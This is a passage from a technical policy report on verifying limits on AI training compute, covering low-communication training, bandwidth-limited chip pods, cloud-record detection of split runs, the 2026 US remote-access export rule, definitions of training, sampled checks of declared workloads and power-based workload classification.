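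The number of chips in each group does not appear in the formula. A group of 10,000 chips can do about 78 times as much work between exchanges as a group of 128, while sending the same amount of data. Limiting only the outside link would therefore do little against a developer with a few large groups, so the rule has to limit group size as well.

### How well low-communication training works

The factor of 500 comes from DiLoCo, a method Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Each group trains its copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then sends out only the change in its weights. The groups average these changes, update the shared model and continue from there.

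Training this way can be less efficient. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each operation, and the chips may also spend time waiting for slow links.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the early experiments. At 150 million parameters, DiLoCo performed about as well as standard training with 500 steps between exchanges. Another team found that at 1.1 billion parameters, it did slightly worse than standard training using the same number of operations with exchanges every 125 steps, and worse still with exchanges every 500. A third team reached 7 billion parameters but apparently did not compare the methods at equal compute.

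Developers have since used the approach for much larger models. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using chips on three continents. The company reported that the chips spent 83–96% of the time computing and the rest waiting.

Covenant-72B, which its developers described in 2026 as the largest run of this kind, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The developers report that it performs about as well as centrally trained models with similar compute, but the comparison is loose because the models also differ in data and design.

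Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, which is a two-hundredth of 10^26 but a twentieth of 10^25, the threshold that Anthropic now recommends. It is still uncertain how much efficiency a much larger run would lose. A commercial developer might reject a method that needs 30% more operations, but a state trying to break a treaty in secret could easily accept it.

### Pods with slow outside links

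Scher and Thiergart propose grouping chips into pods of about 128. Inside a pod, chips could exchange data at the usual 400 gigabits per second or more. Between pods, special network equipment would limit traffic to about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors could check the cables and switches and install cameras without learning anything about the developer's code or data.

The proposal relies on training having to send far more data than text inference, because training sends updates for every weight and text inference sends only tokens. Scher and Thiergart calculate the bandwidth each needs for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in groups of 128 H100s. Each training step took about 6.2 seconds and produced about 810 GB of updates, so each group needed about 131 GB/s in each direction. A pod that reads text for inference needs only about 85 KB/s, around 1.5 million times less.

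Low-communication training narrows this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator could exchange updates every 100 steps and compress them a hundredfold, which would reduce the required bandwidth from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. With a limit of 125 KB/s, training would be about 100 times slower.

That safety margin depends heavily on the assumptions. With 500 steps between exchanges, the same model would train only about 21 times slower. For the 70-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps, hundredfold compression would leave 1.4 GB to exchange every 5,000 seconds. This requires 280 KB/s, so the pod limit would slow training by a factor of only about 2.2. This may not be achievable, because the evidence for hundredfold compression comes from fine-tuning, and the savings from compression and less frequent exchanges may not combine fully. But the estimate suggests that a limit chosen for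 one very large model could be too loose for smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart offer 1 megabit per second as an illustration and expect the figure to need revision as methods improve.

A violator could also split the model itself by putting different layers in different pods. The pods would exchange intermediate results for each token instead of updates for each weight. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, for a model designed to keep these results small, the limit would allow 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Meta's training of Llama processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

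The limit would also slow down permitted work. Loading the Llama model into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let a physical switch open a fast link, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could also exchange updates over that link, but they would run about 28,000 steps of 6.2 seconds between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo experiment. Models that produce images or video might need faster links all the time.

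Reinforcement learning is harder to limit this way. Much of its compute can go into generating answers, which is inference, and the answers are only text, so pods could generate them and send them to one central cluster that updates the weights. The pods would receive new weights only when the fast link opened, so they would be using a slightly old model. Scher and Thiergart similarly warn that interconnect limits might not slow training much if most of the compute went into producing synthetic data.

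Scher and Thiergart rate pods as highly feasible and estimate that deploying them would take less than two years. The pods might need metal cages around them to block hidden radio links. Unlike tamper-responsive enclosures, pods would not constrain a state that openly left a treaty, because its engineers could replace the network equipment.

### Searching for split runs in cloud records

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes leaving the chips connected and looking for split runs in cloud providers' records. Splitting runs is called compute structuring, after a form of financial evasion in which people divide a large payment into smaller ones that banks do not have to report.

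Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training. They also assume that these providers know who their customers are, record the operations, speed and data traffic of each job, and share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator. Finally, they assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. They count their method as successful if evading it takes three years or more, because frontier models will have advanced by then.

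The first algorithm classifies a single job. If the customer declares the job as training, it counts as training. Otherwise the algorithm compares three measurements with thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as potential training. The threshold for total operations is low, about 10^24 for a legal limit of 10^26, because a split run consists of many smaller jobs.

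The second algorithm combines one customer's jobs:

1. It collects the jobs that could be training in every possible time interval.
2. It adds up the operations of jobs that ran one after another.
3. It adds up the operations of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D.
4. It does the same for combinations of successive and simultaneous jobs.
5. It marks the customer for inspection if any total reaches the legal limit, or if any total divided by its time period reaches a threshold R.

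If a customer runs four successive jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations each, the algorithm computes a total of 1.6 × 10^26 and marks the customer for inspection. It would also mark a customer that trained ten unrelated models of 2 × 10^25 operations each, because step 2 does not check whether weights passed from one job to the next. An inspector would have to tell these cases apart.

A developer might also divide a run among several accounts or providers. The algorithm starts from a customer's identity, so it can combine the accounts only if someone has established that they belong to the same customer. Avellar and Grunewald warn that shell companies can conceal ownership, and that software for tracing ownership works only as well as the data it uses.

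Seferis and Fist argue for their method but do not test it on real or simulated workloads, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates, either per job or per customer.

### Whether disguise can only add activity

A developer might try to disguise training as another kind of work. Seferis and Fist argue that this cannot evade their thresholds, because a disguise can add activity but cannot reduce the operations, throughput or bandwidth that training needs.

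This is right for total operations, because adding extra work to a training program does not remove its multiplications. A more efficient algorithm would need fewer operations for the same model, but a compute cap allows that anyway.

The claim is wrong for throughput, because a developer can run the same job more slowly. A run of 10^25 operations averages 1.16 × 10^18 operations per second over 100 days, but half that over 200 days. Setting R to the legal limit divided by three years partly solves this problem, because a customer who always stays below R needs more than three years to reach the limit. But ten apparently unrelated customers, each just below R, could together reach it in under four months.

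The low-communication experiments show that the claim also fails for bandwidth. Seferis and Fist themselves cite a 500-fold reduction, but they argue that the remaining traffic would still be large and follow a regular pattern, and that nobody has shown the method working at the frontier.

The amount of traffic would depend on the threshold D. Seferis and Fist would set D at the size of the model times the number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a 100-day run has 864,000 steps of 10 seconds. Exchanging 140 GB after every step would total about 121,000 TB, so a thousandfold reduction gives a D of 121 TB.

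| Method | Data each group sends in 100 days | Against D = 121 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange every step | 121,000 TB | Over |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 242 TB | Over |
| The same, compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 60 TB | Under |
| The same, compressed a hundredfold | 2.4 TB | Under |

Lowering D would catch the last two, but it would also flag ordinary transfers more often. The training text for the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model takes up about 120 TB, so a customer who moved it from one job to another would send almost as much data as D allows.

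Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if groups could train almost independently, because there would be hardly any traffic to detect. For example, each group might train a separate expert for a mixture-of-experts model, and the developer would then join the experts with some further training. Researchers have tried this only on a much smaller scale than frontier training. If it worked at frontier scale, Seferis and Fist think regulators might need checks built into the hardware. The influence total would cover this case, because the history of the final weights includes the training of every expert.

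### How many customers the throughput threshold would catch

The threshold R is easy to calculate. Three years is about 9.46 × 10^7 seconds, so for a limit of 10^26 operations:

R = 10^26 ÷ (9.46 × 10^7) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second.

About 1,060 H100s, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, reach that rate. The first algorithm uses a job's theoretical number of operations, so it doesn't matter how efficiently the customer uses the chips. If providers measured actual operations instead, and customers averaged 25% of the peak rate, the threshold would correspond to about 4,200 chips.

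Many companies rent around 1,060 H100s for lawful purposes. If cloud providers together rented out a million H100s in blocks of that size, the algorithm would mark more than 900 customers for inspection. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because they expect only a few companies to be able to pay for frontier training. That reasoning is sound for customers with 100,000 chips but not for customers with 1,060.

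The second algorithm also has no minimum duration. As written, it would flag a customer for inspection after a one-hour job on 1,100 H100s, although that job could perform at most 4 × 10^21 operations, 1/25,000 of the limit. Averaging over 90 days would prevent most short jobs from being flagged. But 100,000 H100s at full speed could reach 10^26 operations in twelve days, so a regulator would need a separate alarm for very large clusters.

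Lowering the legal limit makes the problem worse. With a limit of 10^25 operations, R falls to the speed of about 106 H100s, which fit in fourteen ordinary eight-chip servers. A university group could rent that many. The regulator would have to inspect far more customers, or accept that evasion might take less than three years.

### Who could keep the shared account

Any way of enforcing a total limit, including the search through cloud records, depends on combining information from many chips. A single accelerator's readings could be the same in a run on 100 chips as in a run on 100,000, so a guarantee processor that relied only on those readings would make the same decision in both cases.

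If chips are isolated from one another, the only safe rule is to count each chip's operations and cap its lifetime total, with the caps adding up to no more than the limit. With a million chips, each could perform 10^20 operations. An H100 at full speed would reach that cap in 28 hours and then have to stop permanently. Any more generous rule requires several chips to share one operation count.

The guarantee processors could keep this record themselves by passing operation counts along with the data, as in Petrie and Aarne's distributed counter. No outside organisation would have to see the record, but it would omit work done on chips without a guarantee processor.

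An outside authority could instead issue allowances, for example by permitting a project 10^23 operations at a time and stopping when the total reaches 10^26. It would be easy to prove that the project can't exceed the limit if its chips never exceed their allowances. However, the authority would have to decide whether two projects are really one, and the job counter has the same weakness. The authority that approves connections in Petrie and Aarne's encryption scheme could help, because it would have a record of which chips work together.

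Cloud providers are the most practical choice for domestic rules because they already keep billing records. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold, without access to code or data. These records leave out chips that a developer owns, and one provider's records omit what the customer rents from others.

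Avellar and Grunewald describe how auditors could check such an account. In a compute provisioning audit, the provider collects its records of which chips each customer had and for how long. It then calculates:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

The provider adds up all of a customer's jobs, compares the total with the chip-hours on the customer's bills, and reports to the government or an accredited auditor twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium and the access it requires as relatively invasive, and think it could be in place within about a year. They would limit it to large customers in high-risk jurisdictions. Providers would also need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer could split its work among several providers.

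The result depends strongly on utilisation. If the provider can't measure it, Avellar and Grunewald would allow an estimate based on power use or a standard assumption. A customer using 10,000 H100s for six months would perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations at 25% utilisation and just over 10^26 at 65%. A provider using a standard assumption of 25% would therefore clear an unusually efficient customer that had passed the limit.

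Twice-yearly reports are also too slow to stop a large run. At 25% utilisation, 100,000 H100s reach 10^26 operations in 46 days, so a customer could finish training months before the provider reported it. Such reports can support penalties, but they cannot enforce a rule that requires a licence before training.

### The US rule on remote access

Until recently, US export controls mostly did not apply to renting chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm alert, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover cloud computing capacity. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

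Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

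The rule defines significant computing power as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. At 16 bits, it performs half as many operations per second, so its TPP is the same. Using TPP avoids the ambiguity about number formats in the 2023 executive order.

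About 760 H100s exceed the threshold. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations and about five months to perform 10^25. The executive order's cluster threshold was about 67 times higher, at roughly 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. The November rule can use a much lower threshold because it applies only to customers from certain countries, which excludes most of the lawful customers above the throughput threshold.

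The rule limits the capacity available to customers at one time, not the operations they perform, so a provider doesn't need to estimate utilisation. It must, however, know who owns its customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, explains that the requirement also applies if a data centre's use changes after the original export. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue without facing future export restrictions.

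In describing the threshold, Morrison Foerster refers to computing power for "companies" from the listed countries, while Wiley refers to "an entity". The difference matters for a data centre that serves ten unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each. All ten are below the threshold if it applies to each customer separately, but the data centre is far above it if it applies to them together. An engineer writing policy code would have to choose one reading.

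The rule also combines the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Unlike the 2022 chip rule, this description sets no link speed that a manufacturer could design around. But it is less clear how it applies to low-communication training. Suppose a customer rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies and uses its own software to exchange updates over the internet. Each site is below the threshold, and the companies have not linked their facilities, but the customer can train one model on 3,500 chips.

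Officials could decide such a case by looking at what the customer did and why, but a guarantee processor would need a definition of "linked" based on measurable traffic. Any numerical limit in that definition would encourage customers to compress their traffic further to stay under it. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the way it combines data centres as key issues for companies to raise during the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

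## Defining inference and checking declared workloads

A limit on cluster size restricts every large computation, whatever its purpose. Other proposed rules treat training and inference differently. For example, a treaty might stop companies from training new models but let them keep running existing ones. To enforce such a treaty, a guarantee processor needs a definition of training that depends only on things it can observe.

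In ordinary pre-training, the chips run a backward pass, the stored weights change, the result improves a model, and the operator intends all of this. Any of these four features could define training, but they don't always occur together.

### Four definitions of training

A specification could count a computation as training if it includes a backward pass. That would cover how nearly all developers update their models today, but it would miss evolution strategies, which use only forward passes. These methods make many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, run each copy, and shift the weights towards the changes that scored best. According to *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), recent versions are competitive with GRPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning, although models tuned this way lose some earlier abilities.

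*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) goes further and pre-trains a small language model this way. The model's best score, 3.40 bits per byte of text, is poor by current standards. But the model uses only integers, so its arithmetic would also fall outside the EU's compute total, which counts only floating-point operations.

The backward-pass definition also covers work that doesn't train a model. Researchers looking for inputs that make a model misbehave often run a backward pass to find out how to alter the input, without changing the weights.

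A definition based on changes to the stored weights would handle both cases correctly. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, uses a similar definition, counting a stretch of time as training if it contains at least one complete update step. The specification then has to define "weights" to include adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while the original ones stay fixed. A typical adapter might add 262,144 numbers to a layer of 8,192 × 8,192 weights, or 0.4%. Training an adapter doesn't change the original file, so a definition that covered only that file would miss it.

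It also has to leave out working memory. While a model writes an answer, the chip stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them, and some services keep these results between requests. The stored numbers change constantly and affect later outputs, but changing them isn't what people mean by training.

Some models learn during use. The makers of the coding tool Cursor test a new version of their Composer model every five hours and deploy it if it does better, according to a podcast discussion that 张 summarises in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Each update changes the model's weights, so it counts as training. An agent that saves notes and reads them later also improves with use, but its weights don't change.

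Neither definition covers a model that writes text for training another model. A broader definition would count any computation whose output improves a later model. This may be closest to what a regulator cares about, but no processor could apply it in time. An answer written today might become training data next year, and even the operator may not know whether it will. 张 reports that the AI researcher John Schulman said so many open-weight models learn from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude that they all write like it.

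The operator's intention is even harder to observe, because the readings are the same whether a company generates answers for customers or for its own training program. A statute can refer to intention because a court can examine emails and interview staff, but a chip can only record the operator's statement of it, which someone else would have to check.

| Case | Backward pass occurs | Stored weights change | Output improves a later model | Operator intends to train |
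|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writing synthetic training text | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Serving a customer who secretly trains on the outputs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Training an adapter | Yes | Only if adapters count as weights | Yes | Yes |
| Updating a model during use | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
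| Evolution strategies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searching for inputs that fool a model | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
| Converting weights to lower precision for cheaper serving | No | Yes | No | No |

### How much of training is generation

Reinforcement learning is the most important hard case because developers spend so much chip time on it. After each update to the weights, the model must generate a new batch of answers. Developers generate these answers with the same software they use to serve customers (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*).

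| Training run | Measure | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues, ordinary answers | Time per step | 49% |
| The same, long reasoning | Time per step | 58% |
| Earlier studies that they cite | Time per step | 70% to over 90% |
| CantoneseLLM v2, 8 billion parameters, second stage | Time per step | 80.8% |
| CantoneseLLM v2, 30 billion parameters, second stage | Time per step | 86.6% |
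| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | Energy for its own post-training | 87% |

The CantoneseLLM figures come from the developers' report, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026). In an earlier stage with less generation, updating the larger model took 41% of the time and generation took 23%. The Olmo figure comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which describes the generating part of the system as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment".

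These shares would be much lower if they measured operations. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, so if the training program uses every answer once, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer throws away half the answers, the share rises to 40%. Generation takes so long because the model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for memory. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak rate in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pre-training.

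Reinforcement learning may also account for only a small part of the energy used in training. In the final runs for Olmo 3 Think, pre-training and the other shared stages used about 15 times as much energy as the model's own post-training, so generation for reinforcement learning took about 5% of the total. But the Olmo developers also used other models to write and filter training data. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this caused 675 tonnes of carbon emissions, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs in the Olmo 3 family.

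A ban that covered only backward passes or weight changes would therefore still allow a lot of training-related work, which an operator could do in any data centre that permits inference.

### Defining what is allowed

The specification doesn't have to recognise every kind of training. It can define permitted inference narrowly and block everything else:

- an accelerator starts a batch only if the program and the hash of every set of weights it uses, including adapters, are on an approved list;
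- the weights keep that hash for as long as they are in use;
- data leaves the cluster only in a permitted form, such as text, and only up to a set volume per day.

A processor on the data path can block both the start of a batch and the release of data, so it can enforce the first and last conditions directly. Checking the hash also looks feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that twelve hashing circuits, taking up 13% of a common reprogrammable chip, could process about 410 gigabits per second. At that rate, hashing all 80 GB of an H100's memory would take about 1.6 seconds.

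However, an unchanged hash only shows that the approved copy is intact. The operator could train a second copy elsewhere in memory, or change the weights and restore them before the next check. The processor therefore needs an account of everything else the accelerator does.

The output limit has a similar weakness. Suppose each of 100,000 chips writes 2,000 tokens per second, the rate that *Fingerprinting* assumes. A token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry about 17 bits. If any sequence of tokens counted as text, the 800 GB of weights in the invented 400-billion-parameter model could leave the data centre in about half an hour. Somebody therefore also has to check that the approved model produced the text.

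Even if all three conditions held, an approved model could still write synthetic text or answers for a training run elsewhere, which a regulator might not want. Writing the 7.5 trillion tokens in the invented example took 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which 100,000 H100s at 25% of their peak rate could perform in a week. A volume limit low enough to prevent this would also prevent the data centre from serving customers at near its capacity.

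An approved model can also become more capable without further training if it uses more compute at inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU's compute threshold and the rescinded US order impose no duties on inference. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 training operations if the model can reason for longer or make many attempts. A short approval test could therefore miss what the model can do with a larger inference budget.

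The same conditions would block a lot of legitimate work. A company fixing a dangerous flaw in its model would need approval for the new weights. Cursor's five-hour cycle could require almost five approvals a day. Customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service, each with its own weights or adapter. Researchers who study how models work need the intermediate results, which a text-only rule would keep inside the cluster. A regulator could set aside some chips for small training runs and research, but those chips would need their own compute cap or cluster limit.

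### Declaring operations and checking a sample

A developer could declare that it uses a data centre for inference, but a label of this kind is hard to verify. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims that 80% of its compute goes to inference and 20% to training, when the whole facility is training one model. They propose that developers declare individual operations, which a guarantee processor can check:

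1. The developer declares each operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a transfer between chips, either in advance or as it runs.
2. The processor records the operation and identifies the data that went in and came out.
3. The processor recomputes a random sample of the results and compares them with what the accelerator produced.
4. The processor applies the rule to the record.

If a program declares all its operations in advance, the processor can reject forbidden work before it starts, but programs whose steps depend on the data, such as mixture-of-experts models, have to declare operations as they run. For permitted inference, the record should match the approved program. Every multiplication by weights should use an approved set of weights, and no intermediate result should later serve as a weight.

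The sample can be small. Suppose a fraction f of the recorded operations are false and the processor checks n of them at random. Each check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f, so the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of operations are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many operations the record contains, but it rises quickly as f falls. The table shows how much work each fraction represents on 100,000 H100s running at full speed for a year.

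| Fraction of operations misdeclared | Checks for 95% detection | Operations hidden in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 1% | 299 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3.2 × 10^23 |

On a cluster this large, 1% is enough to train a model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A regulator should therefore derive f from the smallest training run it wants to detect.

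The formula relies on three assumptions. The operator must commit to the record before learning which operations the processor will check, or it could cheat only on the unchecked ones. The sample has to give more weight to larger operations, because the operator could otherwise hide one huge multiplication among thousands of small ones. A false entry also has to fail whenever the processor checks it. If the processor recomputes only one number in a large matrix and the operator has changed 1% of the numbers, that check has a 1% chance of finding the change.

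Most importantly, sampling can find false entries in the record, but no number of checks will reveal an operation that the accelerator performed and that never entered the record. Petrie and Aarne warn that hidden state inside an accelerator and badly timed checks could also leave ways to evade the checks. In their interlock arrangement, the processor at least receives every instruction and all the data that enters the accelerator.

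### What the checks cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about 10 kernels per second and that each kernel takes about 1 KB to describe, so each accelerator adds 10 KB per second to the record. If 100,000 accelerators work on one task, the record grows by 1 GB per second, or about 86 TB a day. Each processor would soon run out of space if it stored the whole record. For most rules, each processor would have to analyse part of the record and exchange summaries with the others, perhaps whenever the developer saves the weights.

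The estimate of 10 kernels per second looks low for text generation. *Fingerprinting* gives a time of about 30 milliseconds to generate one token. At that speed, a model with 80 layers and four multiplications by weights in each layer would perform more than 10,000 multiplications per second. If each had its own 1 KB entry, the record would grow by about 10 MB per second per accelerator. But the sequence is the same for every token, so the processor could store it once and count the repetitions.

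Petrie and Aarne propose a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, which could redo about 0.5% of a fully busy accelerator's work. If the accelerator runs 10 kernels per second, the processor would take about 19 seconds to redo one. A single processor would need about 96 minutes to redo 300 kernels, but 300 processors in a cluster could redo one each at the same time.

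Freivalds' algorithm is a standard shortcut for checking matrix multiplications. To check whether A × B = C, the processor picks a random vector r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. For 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, this takes nearly 3,000 times fewer operations than repeating the multiplication. The check is highly reliable in exact arithmetic but less so on accelerators, because they round their results.

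### Rounding differences

Two chips can run the same workload correctly on the same inputs and still get different results. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the representable numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Chips may add the parts of a long sum in different orders, so hashes of their results may not match.

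One solution is to accept any result within a small tolerance, but a cheater can then make changes that stay within it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on inference by searching for the smallest changes to intermediate results that would alter a model's output. In bfloat16, many of these changes were no larger than ordinary rounding errors. The 32-bit format made rounding errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, so they were clearly smaller than the changes needed to alter the output. For training, bfloat16 was good enough, because planting a hidden behaviour in the weights required changes far larger than the rounding errors.

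A tolerance that is too strict causes false alarms. At 19 seconds per check, a cluster of 100,000 processors would make about 450 million checks a day. Even if only one check in a million raised a false alarm, the cluster would have about 450 a day.

The alternative is to make results exactly reproducible. *Fingerprinting* cites evidence that inference already gives bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, kernels and number of requests processed together stay the same. In 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released kernels whose results don't depend on the number of requests, reportedly with little loss of speed. A guarantee processor has a different design from the accelerator, so it would have to imitate the accelerator's rounding exactly. Researchers have built software models of Nvidia's tensor cores that could help, but nobody has yet extended them to a complete inference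 system.

### Software that offers only permitted operations

A developer could avoid some of this checking by using a restricted software framework. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the hardware accept only programs written in a framework that leaves out forbidden operations or has developers supply the information a rule needs, such as the number of layers in a model. This would prevent false alarms, because any program the framework accepts would comply automatically. But developers would have to rewrite their software, and adapting an existing framework such as PyTorch, which was not designed to resist attack, could introduce security flaws.

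Control over the weights matters more than the choice of operations. If a framework omits the backward pass but lets the operator supply any weights, the operator could still train a model with evolution strategies, which need only forward passes and a little arithmetic. A general matrix multiplication function is also enough to build a backward pass. For an inference-only rule, a single function that takes text and returns the output of an approved model would be safer.

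### Working systems and designs in 2026

Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE, the most complete working example of declared and sampled work. It lets a customer check that a cloud company fine-tuned and ran a model as agreed, without seeing the weights. The company divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. It saves the data at the edges of each block and sends the customer hashes. The customer later picks blocks at random, and a protected area of an ordinary processor recomputes them. Because the output of one block is the input of the next, the separate checks combine into a check of the whole run.

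AFTUNE increased training time by 11–28% for a model with 14 billion parameters and by 18–36% for one with 8 billion. Larger blocks added less time but gave fewer chances to catch small changes. For the larger model, 2,048 training examples produced 179–304 GB of saved data, and checking a block took 30 to 122 seconds. These overheads are well above the 5% that Petrie and Aarne consider a significant burden even when regulation requires the system. They are still far below those of full cryptographic proofs, which can take up to 15 minutes for a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters.

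Jin and colleagues also calculated the probability of detecting different kinds of cheating for the 8-billion-parameter model, with blocks of four layers and eight steps.

| What the company does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
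| The same | 10% of the blocks that read training data | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

In the last row, all the altered weights are in one block, so checking half the blocks finds them half the time. Knowing where cheating would appear helps a great deal, as the two rows on training data show. A regulator looking for hidden training would have less information than AFTUNE's customers, who supply the data and choose the settings. Customers also can't use AFTUNE to find out whether the company trained something else on other chips.

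*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies a similar approach to inference alone. Its method checks a few random parts of the computation, on the reasoning that two models with sufficiently different outputs must also differ in their intermediate results. This takes milliseconds, while earlier proofs took minutes, but it gives only approximate assurance and assumes the model was trained correctly.

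*Fingerprinting* instead checks everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Taps on the outside cables hash all the data and send only the hashes to the inspectors. Optical splitters let the operator confirm that the inspectors receive nothing else, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. The operator keeps the original data. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching requests and answers for a separate facility to re-run. Scher and Thiergart consider a facility that both sides trust with such secrets "a tall order".

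Storage would be affordable. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, 100,000 chips serving text would produce about 1,260 million GB a year. Storing that would take about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. But this work is still a design, with no hardware built. Its software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a single data-centre link typically carries 100 gigabits per second.

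The design would also leave some room for hidden messages. Inspectors who re-run an answer have to tolerate small rounding differences, and an operator could use these to hide about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need 3.7 days to leak the hypothetical model's weights, instead of half an hour. The hidden channel could carry about 2.5 MB per second, roughly nine times what a group of chips would need to join a split run of a 70-billion-parameter model with hundredfold compression. Exactly reproducible inference would close most of this channel.

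In April 2026, Ansari rated both replaying training records and flexHEG-based claims about workloads as "requires R&D". In the September review of inference, Ansari found that 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing inference already have a basis in commercial technology, but rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

A state in that position would control the chips and could use any capacity the declared work left spare. Scher and Thiergart propose to limit this through compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that its verified work leaves too few chip-hours for a forbidden training run. However, a chip can be occupied for an hour and do very little arithmetic. In the Olmo project, the chips that updated the weights during reinforcement learning were idle about 75% of the time while they waited for answers. If 100,000 H100s served a model at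 20% of their peak rate, the unused capacity would reach 10^26 operations in about two weeks. A hidden program could not use all of that capacity, because it would have to share memory and data links with the declared work. But a tenth of it would still provide 10^25 operations in the same two weeks, and the chip-hour accounts would show every chip as fully occupied.

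## Detecting undeclared training from power and chip telemetry

A hidden program leaves no entry in the operator's records, but it still draws power and takes up memory. A workload classifier uses such signs to estimate what kind of computation a chip or a whole data centre is running. Because the estimate is statistical, a regulator needs to know the classifier's error rate and how much it rises when the operator tries to disguise the workload.

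### Why training looks different from inference

Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass and an update to the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw briefly drops. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this dip is the most recognisable sign of training in a chip's current draw.

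Training also needs more memory than inference. For each weight, the chip stores a gradient, computed in the backward pass. It usually also stores running averages of past gradients and a more precise copy of the weight. A common setup takes 16 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for inference with 16-bit weights. However, a busy inference service fills its spare memory with intermediate results from users' requests, so a full memory is weak evidence of training.

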